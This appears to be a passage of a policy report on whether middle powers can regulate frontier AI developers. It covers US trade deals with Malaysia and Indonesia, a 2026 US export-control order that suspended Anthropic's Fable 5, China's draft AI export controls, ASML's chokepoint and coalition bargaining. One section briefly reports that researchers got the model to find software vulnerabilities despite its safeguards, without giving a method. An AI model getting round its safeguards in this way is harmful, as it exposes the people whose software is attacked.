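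These promises leave most methods of enforcement available. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing, and the United States signed with Indonesia less than three weeks after Indonesia lifted its own block. The promises would matter more if the two countries tried to inspect models or keep data within their borders. Malaysia would probably break its promise on proprietary knowledge if it kept a model off the market until the developer handed over the weights. A demand for test results would be easier to defend. Indonesia would find it hard to require local storage of personal data after agreeing that the data is safe in the United States.

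The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the day after Indonesia signed, before either agreement had entered into force. The two countries had made their promises largely to reduce those tariffs, so they lost much of their reason to bring the agreements into force, and the legal status of the digital clauses has been uncertain since. The United States can still threaten Section 301 tariffs, as it has with Brazil, but it has to investigate before imposing them, and the Brazilian case took a year.

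### How the United States withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

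The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department's export-control office, BIS, tell one company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or consult anyone outside the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

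Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

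Lawyers also doubt that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. The department could argue that foreigners might collect enough answers to train a copy. According to the essay, this argument is weak, because export rules let companies give foreign employees in the United States a program's machine-readable form even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS didn't have it.

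A company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls on June 30. A state facing a similar cutoff couldn't count on an American court to end it quickly.

### Who lost access, and why cloud customers did too

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could tell roughly where its users were but could not reliably check their nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on July 1 and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

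Amazon's cloud company, AWS, had offered Fable 5 both through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on Amazon's own infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). The license requirement applied to the two models whoever delivered them, so using Bedrock wouldn't have protected a bank from a dispute between Anthropic and Washington. Amazon probably couldn't have checked the nationality of every employee at every business customer either.

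Local servers wouldn't have solved the problem, because the letter covered "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. If Amazon had run a copy of Fable 5 in Jakarta for an Indonesian bank, the order would have covered that too. Data residency rules can keep the bank's records in Indonesia, but they don't give the bank a right to keep using the model.

The US government got more from Anthropic in 18 days than any middle power has got from a frontier developer. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often, for users everywhere. DW reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose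 the controls.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, so removing Fable 5 did little for security. The company complied anyway. Indonesia can threaten only what a company earns in Indonesia, while the American government could prosecute Anthropic and stop it from selling its best models anywhere abroad.

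### Could Washington cut off a single country?

The June order was about hacking, and nothing suggests that the United States meant it as a punishment for foreign regulation. A cutoff aimed at one country would be easier to carry out, because developers already geoblock countries by internet address and billing details and wouldn't need to check anyone's nationality. The American government could also withhold only the strongest models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the United States may be moving toward giving different countries different versions of the same system.

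A cutoff would be harder to justify legally, because Brazil isn't one of the countries in the military intelligence regulation and a dispute over takedown orders has little to do with national security. The larger obstacle is that a cutoff would hurt the company it was meant to help. If Brazil threatened to block ChatGPT and the United States responded by withdrawing it from Brazil, OpenAI would lose the same customers. A tariff on sugar would be a more natural way to retaliate on OpenAI's behalf, because it costs the company nothing.

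Cutoffs also encourage customers to find other suppliers. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians in France and the Netherlands called more loudly for European control over AI after the June order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't stop anyone from using them.

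### China's draft controls

China may not be a secure alternative. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. People abroad could still use the model through a website, an app or an API. The American order of June, by contrast, cut off that kind of use.

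Under the Chinese draft, a person in São Paulo could keep using DeepSeek's app, but a Chinese developer might need a license to install its newest model on a bank's servers there. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for future exports of open-source technology.

The exemption protects a company in Jakarta that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro today. It doesn't guarantee the company the next version, because Beijing can delay even a simple license. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could change its mind about open releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted to prevent misuse. The list isn't final, but ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies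 must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### Can a state threaten to block a service it fears losing?

Residents lose access to a chatbot whether their own government blocks it or a foreign government cuts it off with export controls. A government that could easily do without the service has little to fear from a cutoff and can believably threaten a block, while one whose hospitals and banks depend on it is vulnerable to a cutoff and would struggle to make that threat believable.

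Suppose that blocking one chatbot would cost residents of the hypothetical country only $5 million a month in extra work and inconvenience, because most would switch to a rival. A three-month block would cost them $15 million, which the government might accept to get a filter that protects children. If there were no good rival, the cost might be $60 million a month, or $180 million over three months, and the company would rightly doubt the threat. The home government can create this second situation by restricting the rivals' models as well. The availability of Chinese models limits how far the United States can do this, but probably not for tasks that need the very best model.

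The home government may not have to retaliate. In the first calculation of when a company gives in, the company stood to lose $26 million from a block and fines, and the change the state wanted would cost $5 million. The company would comply if it saw more than a 19 percent chance that the state would act. Its initial estimate was 50 percent. If a warning from Washington lowered that estimate below 19 percent, the company would refuse.

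So far, governments have mostly blocked AI services they could do without. Grok had several close competitors when governments blocked it in January 2026, and few businesses relied on ChatGPT when Italy acted against it in 2023. A threat to block a service is more believable if the government can exempt important users, for instance by blocking a chatbot's consumer app but leaving hospitals' API access alone. The government can also block only the harmful feature, or cut off only the developer's revenue by banning payments.

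Some allies want guarantees that they won't lose access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that governments tried at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for the most advanced AI. Such a scheme could protect a member from a sudden cutoff, but it would also give Washington another benefit to withhold from a country whose rules it disliked. A member might then be more cautious about enforcing its own rules.

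### Do the Netherlands' chipmaking machines give it leverage?

A state might have more power if it controlled something the developers need. The best candidate is the Netherlands, because ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Dylan tested this in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China its DUV immersion machines, which are less advanced but can still make fairly modern chips.

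The Dutch gave in to American pressure, but their delay made them look powerful. They agreed in January 2023 to limit sales of the machines to China, but introduced controls only in June, and in September issued licenses that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China bought 45 percent of these machines in 2023, up from 26 percent the year before. The United States had already restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, which American officials described as a down payment to win Dutch support.

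The interviews suggest a different explanation. Officials said the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked the extra licenses soon after the Americans learned of them. Dylan also argues that the United States would have restricted its own companies only if it expected this to slow China's chipmaking.

Throughout the talks, the United States could have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. One official called this a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked former American officials why they hadn't used it sooner, they most often said they valued the alliance. Some had worried that allies would redesign products to avoid American parts. None mentioned the risk that the Dutch would retaliate.

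If the Netherlands stopped deliveries of ASML's most advanced machines, the United States could cut off parts for them, then extend the dispute to finance or defense. The machines' light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a license from the US Department of Energy.

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have real leverage:

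1. It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. It can withstand escalation, including in unrelated areas, for as long as it needs to.

The Netherlands met the first condition but apparently not the other two, which supports Leicht's warning against using the chip supply chain as leverage.

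This is one case, though, and the article is a preview of a longer paper that doesn't yet say how many officials Dylan interviewed. Former officials may also remember themselves as less worried than they were. More importantly, the Dutch don't seem to have threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. The officials served under President Joe Biden, who valued alliances highly. Under a president who doesn't, the United States might use the rule immediately, but an ally might also feel freer to retaliate.

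A halt in deliveries would also work slowly, because developers could keep using the chips they had and chipmakers the machines already in their factories. The shortage would grow over months or years, while the Dutch economy would suffer from the first week. Malaysia could put pressure on developers faster by refusing permits for moving chips or closing a working data center, but developers can replace its sites more easily than ASML's machines.

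Brazil's position is almost the opposite of the Netherlands'. It has withstood American tariffs for much of the time since August 2025, but it supplies nothing essential to frontier developers. A group of states might meet all three conditions together, but the Dutch would then have to risk their largest technology company for a rule that mattered mostly to other states.

### What could middle powers do together?

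Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or have larger powers decide for them. On AI, they could act together by building something of their own or by using their combined markets as leverage in negotiations.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose shared regional AI capability, among other measures. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where American control of GPS led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But frontier models fall behind in months, unlike navigation satellites, which do the same job for many years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the leading models grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. A regional group could more realistically share servers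 for open-weight models and a team of testers than train its own frontier model. Sharing these would make each member less dependent on the company it wanted to regulate.

Combined markets could give states more influence over the developer. In the earlier example, sixteen similar countries together threatened a company with an expected loss of $208 million, just enough to make it accept a delay to a global launch that would cost it $200 million. That coalition would be fragile, because if one country dropped out, the expected loss would fall to $195 million and the company would refuse. The company could therefore offer any one member an investment worth less than $5 million to leave and still save money. To withstand such offers, a coalition needs more than the minimum number of members. With twenty, the expected loss would be $260 million, and the company would have to win over five of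 them.

The home government can divide the coalition too. It could exempt one member from a tariff or give that member early access to a new model, giving up little in either case. Members would need a reason to refuse such offers. They could agree that all of them would respond to a tariff on any one, or share benefits such as test results and computing power only with countries that stayed in the coalition.

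The European Union comes closest to this. Its members can't make separate tariff deals, and since the end of 2023 a law called the Anti-Coercion Instrument has let the EU respond when another country uses trade pressure to change a member's policy. A large enough majority of governments can approve the response, so no single member can veto it. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have no such arrangement with one another. Their interests also differ, since Malaysia wants American chips for its data centers and Brazil wants to sell aircraft to American airlines.

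### Why regulators acted separately on Grok

The Grok case was a good opportunity for joint action because many governments objected to the same images at the same time. But Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked the chatbot and lifted the block on their own, so X could negotiate with them separately.

The regulators probably acted separately mainly because it was faster. People were making new images every hour, and Indonesia could order a block in a day under an existing regulation, while agreeing on common terms with other governments could have taken weeks. The regulators also worked under very different laws, from Indonesia's ban on prohibited content to Brazil's data protection rules. Some could order a block before investigating, while others had to investigate before they could punish anyone.

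Even regulators that investigate together usually have to decide separately. Britain's and Australia's privacy regulators opened a joint investigation of Clearview AI in 2020. Australia ordered the company to delete its data in 2021, and Britain fined it in 2022, each under its own law.

Governments also had little need for a coalition to get what they wanted from X. A filter costs far less than a delayed launch, so a threat from one or a few countries could be enough. Cooperation would have helped them more afterwards, when they had to decide whether X had kept its promises. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could have sent Grok the same test requests and agreed to lift their blocks only when it passed in all three countries. This would have needed only a few officials and no treaty, and X couldn't have satisfied one government with assurances another had already found false.
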